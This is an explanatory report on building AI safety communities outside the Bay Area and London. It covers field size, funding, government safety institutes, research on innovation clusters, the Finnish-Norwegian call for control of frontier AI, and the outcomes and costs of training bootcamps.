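# Building AI safety communities in Europe and beyond the Bay Area and London

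## Where AI safety work is done and by whom

AI safety is research, policy work and advocacy meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, including the loss of human control over it. Most safety researchers, and most of the people who fund and train them, work in the San Francisco Bay Area or London. Both are hubs, meaning city regions where safety organizations, funders and AI companies are close together. Smaller communities have formed in continental Europe, India, East and Southeast Asia, Africa, Latin America, Australia and New Zealand. Some consist of a university reading group and one grant, while others include a government institute.

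### What the work consists of

Technical research deals with the AI systems themselves. Researchers look inside a model to explain its behavior (interpretability), train it to act as its developers intend (alignment training), or attack it on purpose to find out where its safeguards fail (red-teaming). *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026) used a language model to classify, by title and abstract, every paper accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the main machine-learning conferences. It classed 2,328 of 55,794 papers as AI safety, including 657 on interpretability and 457 on alignment training. Only 26 dealt with policy and governance, as expected at engineering conferences. The count leaves out a good deal of technical work that appears only in workshops, preprints and blog posts.

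People who work on policy draft rules and standards and advise officials, and advocates try to persuade legislators and the public. Field-building brings people, money and institutions into AI safety work. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, lists fellowships, university groups, shared offices, events and grantmaking as examples.

Job postings give a rough idea of the mix of work in AI safety. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026) covers three years of safety and security postings on the 80,000 Hours job board, up to March 2026. Research was among the main skills for 43% of postings, policy for 24%, software engineering for 21% and information security for 19% (a posting could have several). Among leadership roles, 52% called for management and under 9% for research. Training programs, however, mostly train researchers.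 Two field-building organizations, Kairos and Constellation, estimated that about 2,000 research fellows and only about 300 other fellows would go through programs in 2026, according to 80,000 Hours. Someone starting a community in a new city will probably find it easier to copy an existing research fellowship than to find a person who can run the organization.

### What an ecosystem needs

An AI safety ecosystem consists of the organizations, funders, training programs, university groups and officials that support safety work in one place. To function, it needs people, mentors, money, legal status, and access to models and officials.

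People who want to work on AI safety are much easier to find than people who can mentor them or run programs. 80,000 Hours reports that one round of a policy fellowship at IAPS, an American think tank, drew thousands of applications, while a job helping to run the fellowship drew only a few qualified applicants. In late 2025 MATS, a research-training program that began at Stanford, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that safety organizations cannot grow faster because they lack senior researchers to supervise junior ones. If the hubs lack supervisors, the shortage is probably worse in a city with thirty keen students and nobody who has led a safety project.

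Funding comes from few sources. Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving in late 2025, appears in the acknowledgments of 120 of the conference papers covered by *How much of ML research is about AI safety*. The next most common philanthropic funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, appears in 10.

A group also needs legal status, either its own or another organisation's, to receive a grant, sign a lease or employ anyone. A fiscal sponsor is a registered charity that receives and administers grants for a group without its own legal status. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative does something similar for university researchers. It manages research expenses for 26 groups, according to *AI safety ecosystem research notes*, by a contractor who mapped the field for MATS in spring 2026.

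Access to models depends on the kind of research. Anyone with enough computing power can study an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its trained parameters, but testing a company's unreleased model requires an agreement with the company. Access to officials depends mostly on living near them. Of the two hubs, only London is a capital, so a policy researcher in Brussels or Canberra may be better placed to meet officials than one in Berkeley.

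*There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* uses "hub" in the smaller sense of a local center with a shared office. It argues that such a center relieves new founders of logistical work and gives people considering a career change somewhere to meet those already in the field.

### How many people, and where

80,000 Hours estimates that the number of people working full time on risks from advanced AI grew from a few dozen in 2017 to over a thousand in 2025. The 2025 figure is based on a list of 70 technical organizations and 45 others, which the compiler found using web searches and an AI research tool. The compiler then visited their websites and estimated the full-time staff of each, counting about 600 people in technical work and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. The total in 2022 was roughly 400.

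This count covers people at organizations known for safety work, and its estimates for individual organizations can be far off. It lists 10 people at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, but a member of the center would count 18 on the technical side alone. It lists 25 at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, though a researcher there thinks only about a quarter of the centre's work is relevant. It also leaves out academics who work on safety problems without using the label, and many Chinese groups.

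Figures for BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses, also suggest that the estimate of 1,100 people is too low. BlueDot has reached more than 7,000 people, and 80,000 Hours says that nearly 1,000 of them now have full-time safety jobs. Those alumni alone would make up almost all of a field of 1,100. More likely, the headcount is too low, BlueDot defines safety jobs more loosely, or both.

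A better census would still have to decide what to count. *AI safety ecosystem research notes* reports that the same people were repeatedly listed at several organizations, often because they had funded them, while contractors were not listed at all. At some charities, only a fraction of the work concerned AI, and many websites looked as if someone had built them quickly in a burst of enthusiasm.

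A list of organizations can miss many safety researchers. Of the 954 safety conference papers from 2026 whose full text was available for *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, only 150 had a link to a safety organization or funder on the study's list. In 2019, 5 of 9 did. The study's researchers think they missed about a tenth of such links, but even with those included, more than four in five of the 2026 papers had no link to a listed organization or funder.

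The clearest tally by city is small and dates from May 2024 or earlier. A comment under *Alignment related jobs outside of London SF* counted 112 safety and policy roles on the 80,000 Hours job board, of which 61 were in San Francisco, 16 in London, and 35 elsewhere or remote. The two hubs therefore had about two-thirds of the openings. The count covers vacancies on one day on an English-language board, so it would not include jobs at a university in Munich or Seoul that hires through its own channels.

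Government jobs are concentrated too. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* found 386 postings from public institutions, most of them in the United States and Britain. The UK AI Security Institute alone posted 215 of them.

Publications are spread far more widely. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project at Georgetown University, counts articles by the country of their authors' institutions. The table uses figures from ETO's *AI safety* page. "Most cited" means the 10% of each year's articles with the most citations.

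| Country | Articles, 2019–2024 | Share of world total | Growth, 2019–2024 | Articles among the most cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 21% | 66% | 1,643 |
| China | 6,772 | 12% | 365% | 916 |
| Germany | 2,588 | 5% | 139% | 264 |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 4% | 119% | 313 |
| India | 2,327 | 4% | 1,481% | 100 |
| Canada | 1,486 | 3% | 137% | 209 |
| Australia | 1,186 | 2% | 177% | 230 |
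| France | 1,159 | 2% | 109% | under 100 |
| Italy | 1,047 | 2% | 176% | 100 |
| Japan | 931 | 2% | 130% | under 100 |

Carnegie Mellon in Pittsburgh published the most articles (646), followed by Tsinghua University in Beijing (588). Stanford and Berkeley, both in the Bay Area, published 445 and 412, and the Technical University of Munich published 340. India's output grew fastest, but only about 4% of its articles are among the most cited, compared with 14% of American and 19% of Australian articles.

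According to ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, a machine-learning model selects the articles behind these numbers using a very broad definition of safety, with some false positives. The data cover only articles with English titles and abstracts, so they omit work published solely in Chinese, and presumably work published solely in Japanese, Korean or Spanish. Some articles also lack information about where their authors work, which lowers every country's share. The shares also change between releases. In the previous release, which covered 2018 to 2023, the United States had 30%.

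The job tally roughly covers the people who would say they work in AI safety, while the article count includes thousands of academics who have written on a related technical problem and may never have heard of the organizations in the hubs. For someone starting a community in Germany or India, this second group is a large pool of potential recruits.

### Early groups outside the hubs

Some of the earliest safety work in Europe began outside London. The Foundational Research Institute started in Switzerland in 2013 to study how to avoid future suffering on a vast scale, including any that advanced AI might cause. It moved to Berlin and then, around 2020, to London, where it became the Center on Long-Term Risk. As of 2024, the center still took occasional remote fellows but preferred people to come to its London offices, according to a comment in *Alignment related jobs outside of London SF*.

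The AI Safety Camp brought together people new to the field to work in small teams on a research question for some weeks. It first met in Gran Canaria in April 2018, then in Prague that October, and later moved online. Prague also hosted a summer school on AI alignment from 2018, and a research group on the alignment of complex systems later formed at Charles University there.

The hubs were attracting people and organizations before any of these groups existed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the first organizations in the field, was founded in 2000 in the US state of Georgia. GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy grew, began in New York. Both moved to the Bay Area, largely to be nearer to their funders. Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley gave researchers another reason to go there, as Google DeepMind did in London. Each arrival made the place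 more attractive to the next group. Outside the hubs, the Prague efforts that have lasted rely on a university, and the camp survived by giving up a fixed location.

### AI safety institutes and their network

Since 2023, governments have set up AI safety institutes (AISIs), which are not drawn to the same places as other employers in the field. They test advanced AI models and advise the state on them, and most have no power to regulate. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 brief from the Brussels think tank CFG, describes the different ways the first ones came about. Britain built a new institute modeled on a startup, with £100 million. The American institute had $10 million for its first year and depended on Congress for more. Singapore gave the role to a research center it had set up in 2022, and France gave it to a partnership between its national computer-science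 institute and its national testing laboratory. The European Union gave it to the AI Office, which also enforces the AI Act.

A new institute does not automatically get to test unreleased models. Some AI companies told CFG that they worked with the British institute because its work was the best, not because it was first.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, governments agreed to cooperate on the science of AI safety. On 21 November 2024, their institutes and offices met in San Francisco and launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024). The members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya was the only African member, and the network did not include India, China or any Latin American country. China later formed its own counterpart, a coalition of existing research institutions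 with no staff and almost no budget. *AI safety ecosystem research notes* nevertheless describes the coalition as effective.

In 2025, the British and American AI safety institutes and their international network all dropped "safety" from their names. The British body became the AI Security Institute and the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In December, after a meeting in San Diego, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, as the UK government announced. MLex also reported the change in *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025). The network kept its ten members, and the testing continued. An organization that wants to work with one of these institutes may now get further by offering help with evaluation than by talking about safety.

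There is some room for such help. According to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the British institute AISI, the network met in Seoul in mid-2026 and completed its first best-practice guidance, intended for evaluators outside government. The guidance covers how to choose benchmarks, make results comparable and draw out a model's full abilities. The French member also advised evaluators short of time, computing power or expertise to first ask what decision the test will inform, then start with light tests and go deeper only if those find something. This approach suits small groups far from the hubs.

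### The summits

The institutes grew up alongside a series of international AI summits, each with a different host:

- Bletchley Park, United Kingdom, November 2023: governments including the United States and China signed a declaration on the risks of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the time.
- Seoul, South Korea, May 2024: governments agreed to link their institutes, and to work with companies on thresholds for severe risk.
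- Paris, France, February 2025: the hosts called it the AI Action Summit and gave more room to investment and adoption.
- New Delhi, India, February 2026: the AI Impact Summit was the first of the series in a developing country.
- Geneva, Switzerland, 2027: Switzerland is due to host the next one.

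## Deciding whether to build outside the hubs

Twenty people in Warsaw or Nairobi who want to work on AI safety can start an organization at home or help one another move to London or the Bay Area. The choice depends partly on whether safety researchers do better work when they live close together, and partly on whether a local organization would bring in people and officials whom the hubs would never reach. If it would, building at home can be right even if each researcher would do slightly better work in London.

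### The case for concentration

Researchers who share an office hear about failed experiments months before they are written up, and often they never are. They also hear the arguments about which problems deserve a year's work. Someone who only reads published work misses much of this, though regular visits to a hub probably make up for some of the loss. Distance still matters less than it would in a secretive industry, because much safety research is free to read online.

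Mentorship is harder to replace. MATS's interviews suggested that the field's main shortage is of senior supervisors, and a hub makes better use of the few it has. A student in a hub whose interests shift can find another supervisor nearby, while a city with only one supervisor has none if that person takes a job in Berkeley. Remote supervision helps beginners get started, but it relies on the same few people. A new community adds to their number only once it has trained or recruited its own supervisors.

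People near the AI companies and funders also learn things early, such as which safety questions a company's staff cannot answer or what a funder would like to see proposed. But it is awkward for them to criticize a likely future employer. Researchers in Prague have the same conflict because they apply for the same jobs, though they meet the companies' staff less often socially.

Finally, concentration saves effort, because ten small communities need ten charities, ten sets of accounts and ten people able to run them. Even *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* concedes that anyone able to set up a new center well could do something else very valuable instead. It also says that a local movement struggles to grow without an office, but an office is hard to justify before there are people to use it. One option is to wait for the people before renting the office. By that standard, the essay treats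 a center in Boston as long overdue and one in Seattle as sensible once there is more momentum.

### What studies of clusters show

Economists have tried to measure how much working in a cluster raises people's output. Moretti's *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors* (2019) used US patents filed between 1971 and 2007 to study the most prolific tenth of inventors, a group of 109,846 people in the version published in the *American Economic Review* (Moretti 2021). For each inventor and year, Moretti related the number of patents to the number of other inventors in the same field and city. The analysis compares inventors with their own record at other times, so the estimated benefit of a big cluster isn't inflated by its attracting people who were always more productive.

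Moretti found that inventors in a cluster 1% larger produce about 0.07% more patents each (an elasticity of 0.0662). Clusters differ enormously in size, and if the relation holds across the whole range, an inventor in a cluster ten times as large produces about 16% more patents, and one in a cluster a hundred times as large about 36% more.

Moretti also looked at what happens when a cluster collapses. In 1996, Kodak employed more than half of the inventors in Rochester, New York. Digital photography then destroyed its main business, and by 2007 the cluster had shrunk by 49% relative to other cities. Over the same years, Rochester inventors outside Kodak and photography became 20.6% less productive relative to inventors elsewhere. At an elasticity of 0.0662, the expected loss would be only about 4%. Either something besides cluster size hurt Rochester's inventors, or losing a dominant employer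 does far more damage than the average relation would imply.

Moretti estimated that the US would produce 11% fewer patents if each field's inventors were spread evenly across cities. Computer scientists in the San Francisco area would become 22.5% less productive, and those in Memphis 23% more productive.

These results are now in serious doubt. Wiebe (2026) re-examined the study in *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Investors*, a comment accepted by the same journal. Inventors may move to a big cluster just as their careers take off, which would make the cluster appear to cause a rise that would have happened anyway. To rule this out, Moretti tracked inventors before and after a move, and separately used the growth of firms' laboratories in other cities to predict changes in cluster size. According to Wiebe's summary in *The Effect of High-Tech Statistical Analysis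 on the P-values of Top Researchers* (2026), the first test uses the wrong model and the second contains a coding error. With both fixed, the results are null. Inventors in bigger clusters do produce more patents, but the cluster may not be the reason. The Rochester comparison uses neither test, but it covers only one city.

Other evidence is mixed. Moretti cites three earlier studies that found no positive spillovers between nearby researchers. *Creation of knowledge through exchanges of knowledge* (2019) examined 29,287 Japanese inventors and found that having many other inventors within a kilometer had a weak or negative effect on their output. The study attributes the benefits of clustering mainly to collaborators exchanging knowledge. If that is right, a researcher in Tallinn with two excellent collaborators in London may lose little by staying, though people usually find collaborators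 by meeting them. *Complex Economic Activities Concentrate in Large Cities* (2018) found that more complex work is more concentrated in large cities, for research papers as well as patents. The Bay Area's share of US patents rose from 12% to over 18% in the fifteen years after 2000, when the internet should have made distance matter less. But the fact that people choose to work in these places doesn't establish that they work better there.

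It is unclear how far these findings carry over to safety research. Over 90% of the patents in Moretti's data came from private firms, and the inventors were already successful. A new safety community consists mostly of beginners, who probably gain more from having experts around than established inventors do, so Moretti's figures may understate the value of a hub in this respect.

The larger difference is that Moretti moved a fixed number of inventors between cities, while a new community can add people to the field. Suppose ten people in a city could do good safety work, and each would produce 36% more in a hub. If eight move and two drop out, the field gets the output of 10.9 people working at home. If only seven move, it gets 9.5, less than the ten it would get from a local organization that employed them all. So even on Moretti's original numbers, building at home produces more if over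 about a quarter of the capable people would otherwise be lost to the field. Wiebe's corrections make a smaller cluster effect more likely, which would lower that threshold. This assumes that the local organization can pay and supervise all ten as well as a hub would, and most new organizations cannot.

### The case for spreading out

A field that asks everyone to move is most likely to lose experienced professionals. *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* notes that many safety jobs require or strongly favor relocation, which is easier for a recent graduate than for someone with a family and a mortgage. The field can also lose founders who might create jobs in their own city. Visas can stop people of any age from moving. The essay's most serious objection to its own proposal is that a local center might keep people at home who would otherwise have moved and done better work. This risk is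 real for a promising 23-year-old who wants to do technical research. A center can reduce it by helping such people leave and by judging itself on where they end up rather than on how many desks it fills.

Most governments are also outside the hubs, and some have legal power over the companies there. The European Commission recently asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where the EU was affected and what they had changed in response, as Uuk reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine companies and remove a model from the market. Few governments have comparable powers, and it is reasonable to doubt that persuading officials in a small country changes what a company in San Francisco does. The Finnish-Norwegian initiative, described below, is a recent test of whether it can.

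A small social circle can share blind spots. *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* notes that the British and Bay Area communities already have different priorities, and argues that this disagreement improves the work of both. But new groups can all make the same mistake if they teach the same introductory course and depend on the same funder. A group that recruits from a local university department or civil service is more likely to hear new ideas, because those people learned to think about risk outside the AI safety community.

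Concentration also exposes the field to one country's politics. When the US Commerce Department renamed the American AI safety institute in June 2025, it also redirected the staff to focus on national-security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, assess AI systems from rival countries, and help protect American companies from foreign regulation. A researcher who had joined to study the loss of human control could find that the job had changed.

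Spreading out is only partial protection, since any government can lose interest. Several small institutes may also be less capable than one large one. Still, institutes elsewhere are useful as insurance to the extent that their staff can carry on without American help.

### Finland and Norway's call for an international body

In September 2026, the leaders of Norway and Finland tried to get other governments to back international control of frontier AI. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, had been struck by warnings from the heads of three American AI companies. He told the news agency NTB that the government would have stepped in if three arms manufacturers had spoken of losing control of their products. Støre was already in close contact with other governments when Digi.no published the interview on 16 September as *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026).

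Five days later, the President of the Republic of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), backed by leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. The signatories wanted companies to accept mandatory testing before release, with enough access for independent evaluators. They wanted governments to share reports of serious incidents and to make sure that every region has the expertise to judge AI systems. They also proposed that UN members explore a new international institution to set standards, make verification possible and convene states when AI reaches agreed levels of capability.

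Support grew quickly, and Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026) counted 26 countries by 25 September, including Kenya, South Africa, Singapore and Kazakhstan. The most powerful AI countries (the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India) had not signed when Stanciuc wrote *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026).

Critics in Norway were unimpressed by the AI call that Støre signed. Morten Goodwin, a professor of AI at the University of Agder, told the broadcaster NRK that Støre's signature does not decide what an American company develops. Malcolm Langford, a law professor in Oslo, pointed out that the call has no treaty, duties or sanctions behind it, and described it as a promise to want to make rules. *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop* (Eriksen, 2026) also reported that Støre accepted that international control would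 work only if the United States and China took part.

On 9 November, seven weeks after the launch, nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed a declaration at a meeting hosted by the French president. The text, which the Dutch government published as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), lists the Finnish-Norwegian call as part of its groundwork. Five of the nine governments had signed the call. The nine also included Britain, France and Japan, which had not signed it in September.

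The companies promised to disclose known risks and to be able to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. On other points, the Paris text is weaker than the call. It supports independent evaluation where "appropriate and proportionate to the risk" rather than mandatory testing, and it replaces the proposed institution with a suggestion that the signatories explore whether a mechanism for sharing information about incidents would help. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026), and a French safety group complained that the declaration was too weak.

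Governments outside the hubs had some influence. Within days they put a proposal for an international institution to the UN, and several of them then helped to get public commitments from leading American companies. Nobody has had to do anything yet as a result of the call, and it is hard to tell how much it contributed to the Paris meeting, since the declaration credits four other efforts alongside it.

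The role of local safety communities is even less clear. *OpenAI-modell var på rømmen. Nå må Norge våkne på KI-sikkerhet* (Johansson, 2026) urged Norway to take AI safety seriously in August, a month before the call. But in the NTB interview Støre talked about warnings from American companies and mentioned no Norwegian group. Warnings from the hubs seem to have influenced a government far from them, which weakens the claim that every country needs its own advocates to get its leaders' attention.

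Local people may matter more after ministers have signed a statement and need someone to work out what it requires. Norway plans to make frontier AI safety its main priority as chair of Nordic-Baltic digital cooperation in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). The Finnish Ministry for Foreign Affairs announced in *Foreign Minister Valtonen to appoint expert group* that the minister had decided to appoint Finnish and international experts to study what AI means for the country's security. Experts whom officials already know have a much better chance of joining such a group than those who introduce themselves after its members have been chosen.

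### When AI does more of the research

AI systems are doing a growing share of safety research, which changes the resources a new community should seek. If one researcher can direct many AI agents, five people with a large computing budget may run more experiments than fifty without one. The number of researchers in a city would then be a poor measure of what it can contribute. Programs that train beginners to carry out well-defined experiments are especially at risk of becoming less useful, because those experiments are the easiest tasks to hand to an AI.

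People still have to choose the question, notice when a result is wrong and decide whether to trust it. They learn this from experienced researchers, so the shortage of supervisors may get worse and the hubs could become more attractive, at least for training. An isolated beginner with a powerful AI assistant can produce a lot of plausible work that nobody nearby can check.

Access to models, especially before their release, will also matter more. The British institute received early access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which a local reading group would be unlikely to get. In most places, the only realistic way to get access to an unreleased model is through a government, so contacts with officials are valuable even to people who only want to do technical work.

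Some of this work needs few people. In an open letter that Uuk describes, three European safety groups warned that the AI Act's most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They urged the EU to build the capacity to check what companies report about, for example, computing use and test results. A handful of specialists with legal authority to see the evidence could do more of this checking than a large research community without it. The signatories in Paris agreed to create a public repository for evaluation material, which could contain red-teaming protocols, benchmarking tools and test results. If they build it, small teams far from the companies will have less of this material to create themselves.

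Shared equipment can create a cluster where none existed. Moretti cites research on Diamond Light Source, a British facility that produces intense X-rays for experiments. After it opened, related research gathered nearby, and output rose within 25 kilometers. A national computing center for safety research might have a similar effect, though probably a weaker one, because researchers can use a computer remotely.

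### Questions to answer about a place

A founder or funder has roughly three options. A full organization has paid staff, legal status and at least a year's funding. A small group might be one part-time organizer who runs courses and meetings with a fiscal sponsor's help. A path abroad means finding promising people and helping them get training and jobs in a hub. The table shows which answers favor each.

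| Question | Full organization | Small group | Path abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can people influence only from here? | A law, regulator or state institute with decisions due soon | Officials are interested but have nothing to decide yet | Nothing at present |
| Who would run it? | An experienced manager who wants to stay | Someone with a few free hours a week | Nobody, or someone with a better use for their time in a hub |
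| Who can supervise research? | At least two senior people who live there | One local person, or mentors who work remotely | Nobody |
| How many capable people would the field lose if they had to move? | More than a quarter of a sizable pool | A few | Almost none |
| What access would researchers have? | Ample computing power, or a route to unreleased models | Open-weight models and modest computing power | Too little for the work they want to do |
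| What happens if the largest backer leaves? | The work can continue for a year | Volunteers can carry on | Trainees keep the contacts they have made |

Some answers matter more than others. Founding an organization should wait until there is someone to run it, however many students have signed up. Supervision is essential for a research institute but matters much less for a policy organization, which can be worth founding with three people if a government is about to make an important decision. The threshold of a quarter comes from the rough calculation above, so for a place close to it, the decision should depend on the answers to the other questions.

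Where it is unclear whether to build, it makes sense to start with a small group and set a date to review the decision, perhaps after six months. Running one course and a few meetings will show who turns up, who does the work and how many would rather move away. In the meantime, the group can send its most mobile members abroad, and some may later return as the supervisors it lacks.

In late 2026, the case for building in Norway depends on the type of work. Its government has made frontier AI safety a priority for 2027 and has agreed to cooperate with Britain on AI security and international governance, as the Cabinet Office announced in *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This is a good reason to found a small policy organization in Oslo now, if a capable person wants to run it. It is a much weaker reason to found a technical research institute,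 which would need several senior researchers even after Norway's year as chair ends.

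## Finding and training the first people

A new group usually begins by teaching. People enter AI safety through some mix of an introductory course or reading group, a bootcamp lasting about a week, a supervised project and a first job. Beginners often go through one of these steps more than once, and experienced professionals may skip one.

### From a first course to a first job

Introductory courses are cheap to run but lose most of their applicants. Volunteers in Germany set one up with weekly discussion groups and two to three hours of work a week. AIS Collab Germany reported that 118 people applied in the winter of 2023 and nearly all got a place, but 55 never came to a session. Attendance among the others fell from about 90% at the start to 40% in the eighth week, and 30 people finished. The next summer, 38 of 83 applicants finished. The organizers put in nine or ten hours for each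 person who finished.

When a course accepts nearly everyone, who keeps attending depends on free evenings as well as commitment. The German organizers suggested compulsory exercises, a clearer warning about the workload, and groups scheduled around participants' availability.

Bootcamps select participants in advance. ML4Good, a program of residential bootcamps that began in France, typically gets 130 to 150 applications per round, interviews about 40 people and takes 20, as Carolina Oliveira, then on its staff, told Gaspar in 2025. ML4Good added the 15-minute interviews because applicants can use language models to fake motivation on a written form. A bootcamp costs about €30,000 on average, or €1,500 per participant, mostly for teachers and the venue. Because participants live on site, dropping out is less of a concern than a lack of follow-up after the bootcamp. ML4Good offers alumni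 little beyond occasional meetups and updates.

A supervised project mainly requires a supervisor's time, and groups that try to save that time tend to lose people. EffiSciences, the nonprofit that created ML4Good, put 20 students, most of them fresh from a bootcamp, into four self-study groups in late 2022. *Introducing EffiSciences AI Safety Unit*, by Dana, Ségerie and Berthet, reports that the remote groups soon stopped meeting, some students gave up once they were on their own, and nobody asked for the help on offer. A weekly meeting in Paris, with a talk and then time to work side by side, grew from a couple of people to about 15 in two months. The German course had a similar problem with its optional projects. It received fewer than five in the first round and two in the second.

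The first job is the hardest step for a local group to influence. EffiSciences found that many of the students it had trained couldn't get a first internship. Experienced professionals can also find it hard to enter the field. In *New talent is coming to AI safety*, 13 professionals with an average of 15 years' experience called it the most complicated career change they had made.

Prospects look better for people who get into selective fellowships. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* traced more than 600 people from nine of them, including MATS, and found that roughly 80% of alumni were still working in AI safety. Over 10% had gone on to another fellowship. But these programs had rejected most applicants, so the 80% figure doesn't show how many people would stay in the field after a beginners' course.

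### ML4Good

EffiSciences started in January 2022 and tried most of the usual formats within about a year. Its talks reached 250 students, of whom about ten stayed in touch. Two hackathons drew 150 students and cost about €12,000, and three of the students became highly involved in AI safety. Two bootcamps, which cost about €900 per participant, had only 36 participants, but 16 of them became highly involved. Dana and colleagues concluded that much of a bootcamp's value lies in getting people started, because participants realize they could do useful work within two years.

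The early bootcamps were mostly programming. EffiSciences' *ML for Good* advertised a free camp in a large rented house for about 20 people with some coding experience and at least a year of higher education that included mathematics. The program ran as follows:

| Day | Content |
|---|---|
| 0 | Arrival and barbecue |
| 1 | Basics of PyTorch, a programming library for neural networks; building an image-recognition network |
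| 2 | Writing the algorithms that train a network; fooling a network with altered inputs and planting a backdoor in one |
| 3 | Building GPT-2, an early language model, from scratch |
| 4 | Experiments on language models; first interpretability techniques |
| 5 | Reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards; free afternoon |
| 6 | Interpretability of image and language models |
| 7 | AI safety literature; discussion of rival research agendas |
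| 8 | Choosing and starting a project |
| 9 | Project work |

*My experience at ML4Good AI Safety Bootcamp*, a participant's account of a March 2024 bootcamp in Britain, describes activities from nine in the morning until nine at night. The participant had taken an online AI safety course in early 2022, but came away defeatist and dropped the subject for about a year. People who stall like this after a first course are an obvious audience for a bootcamp.

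ML4Good now aims at such people. For its summer 2026 round, ML4Good (2026) asked for applicants who had already taken a course, attended a local group's events or read extensively. Its eight-day bootcamps have a technical track and a governance and strategy track. Tuition, food and lodging are free, but participants pay for their own travel unless they need help with the cost.

*ML4G is launching its first ever governance bootcamp* announced that ML4Good would run the bootcamp in July 2025, with no technical knowledge required and about 40% of the material taken from its technical curriculum. By May 2026, a governance bootcamp in Lyon covered how developers train and test language models, the AI Act, and state laws in California and New York. *Experience report ML4Good AI governance bootcamp* is by a project manager with no background in machine learning who attended alongside lawyers, former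 consultants and policy researchers. The project manager spent the final project period on fellowship applications and left unsure whether to work on AI governance full time or contribute from a related field.

The program spread partly through its own participants. A group in Lausanne that grew out of the first French bootcamp organized one in Switzerland in early 2023, and EffiSciences offered teachers, notebooks and logistical advice to organizers elsewhere. Ségerie, the founder, says the bootcamp has been repeated more than 20 times across Europe, Latin America and beyond. AI Safety Atlas' *AI Safety Courses* lists bootcamps in Germany, Britain, South America, Asia and Canada, and ML4Good added South Africa in spring 2026. Oliveira said two full-time staff were running 12 bootcamps in 2025, with contractors teaching. New teachers sometimes work alongside an experienced one first, which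 matters for a group that hopes to run the next bootcamp itself.

Ségerie describes ML4Good as funded by the European Commission. At least one bootcamp received money from Erasmus+, the EU's program for education, training and youth. This is encouraging for other European groups because Erasmus+ is not specific to AI safety. ML4Good has also needed philanthropic money. Open Philanthropy's *ML4Good* (2025) records a grant of £114,504 in January 2025, enough for four or five average bootcamps.

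The program has little outcome data for its size. Ségerie reports that 98% of participants recommend it, which measures how much they liked it. EffiSciences estimated that its first two bootcamps led to safety work that would not otherwise have happened, equal to 7.4 people working full time over the following months. This estimate includes people who were studying, writing blog posts or helping to teach courses, so it is not a count of jobs.

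Ségerie also says that hundreds of professionals have moved into AI safety careers through ML4Good and CeSIA, the French safety center that Ségerie directs. Twenty bootcamps would have had only about 400 participants, which implies a very high success rate unless CeSIA's own courses account for many of these career changes. Ségerie lists the AI Office, MATS and Mistral among the alumni's employers, but a job at Mistral need not involve safety. Similarly, three MATS alumni told MATS in a 2024 survey that they were working on AI capabilities, two of them on teams that train Anthropic's models.

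ML4Good could get much better evidence of its bootcamp's effect with little extra work. Each round, it interviews about 40 people and turns away half. If it checked what both groups were doing two years later, the difference between them would give a rough idea of what the bootcamp had added, especially for candidates close to the cutoff.

### What a career conversion costs

A career conversion is a trainee's move into paid safety work. BlueDot, which runs the field's largest introductory courses, has published one of the few follow-ups that come close to measuring how often this happens. According to its *2022 AI Alignment Course Impact*, 450 people applied for the 2022 course, 342 received offers, and the course cost about £440 per student. Only 18 were already working on AI safety. By early 2024, BlueDot found 123 working on it more or less full time, an increase of 105. BlueDot searched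 for alumni online as well as surveying them, so the figure doesn't depend on who answered the survey, but it may include some unpaid work.

These numbers give an estimate of what a bootcamp spends per conversion. Suppose 140 people apply, the organizers interview 40 and accept 20, and the bootcamp costs €30,000, as at an average ML4Good bootcamp. If participants enter the field at BlueDot's rate (105 out of 342, or 31%), about six of them will convert. That is 4% of the applicants, and about €4,900 per conversion.

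Some of the six would have entered the field without the bootcamp, so the cost per additional conversion is the total cost divided by the number who would not have. BlueDot's figures give an idea of how many that might be. Of its 105 new entrants, 85 already wanted a safety career when they applied. The other 20 had different plans or none, and BlueDot believes most of them would not be in the field without the course.

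| Share who would have entered anyway | Additional conversions from the bootcamp | Cost of each at the bootcamp | Cost of each on BlueDot's 2022 course |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1 | €4,900 | £1,400 |
| Half | 3.1 | €9,800 | £2,900 |
| 81% (85 out of 105) | 1.2 | €25,700 | £7,500 |

The cost per conversion is about five times higher in the last row than in the first, even though both rows describe the same people in the same jobs. A program that publishes only its conversion rate omits the most important number. The last row somewhat understates the course's effect, because the course helped some of the 85 find work sooner. If each of them started work a year earlier because of the course, and the other 20 stay for five years, the 85 account for almost half of the extra years of work it produced.

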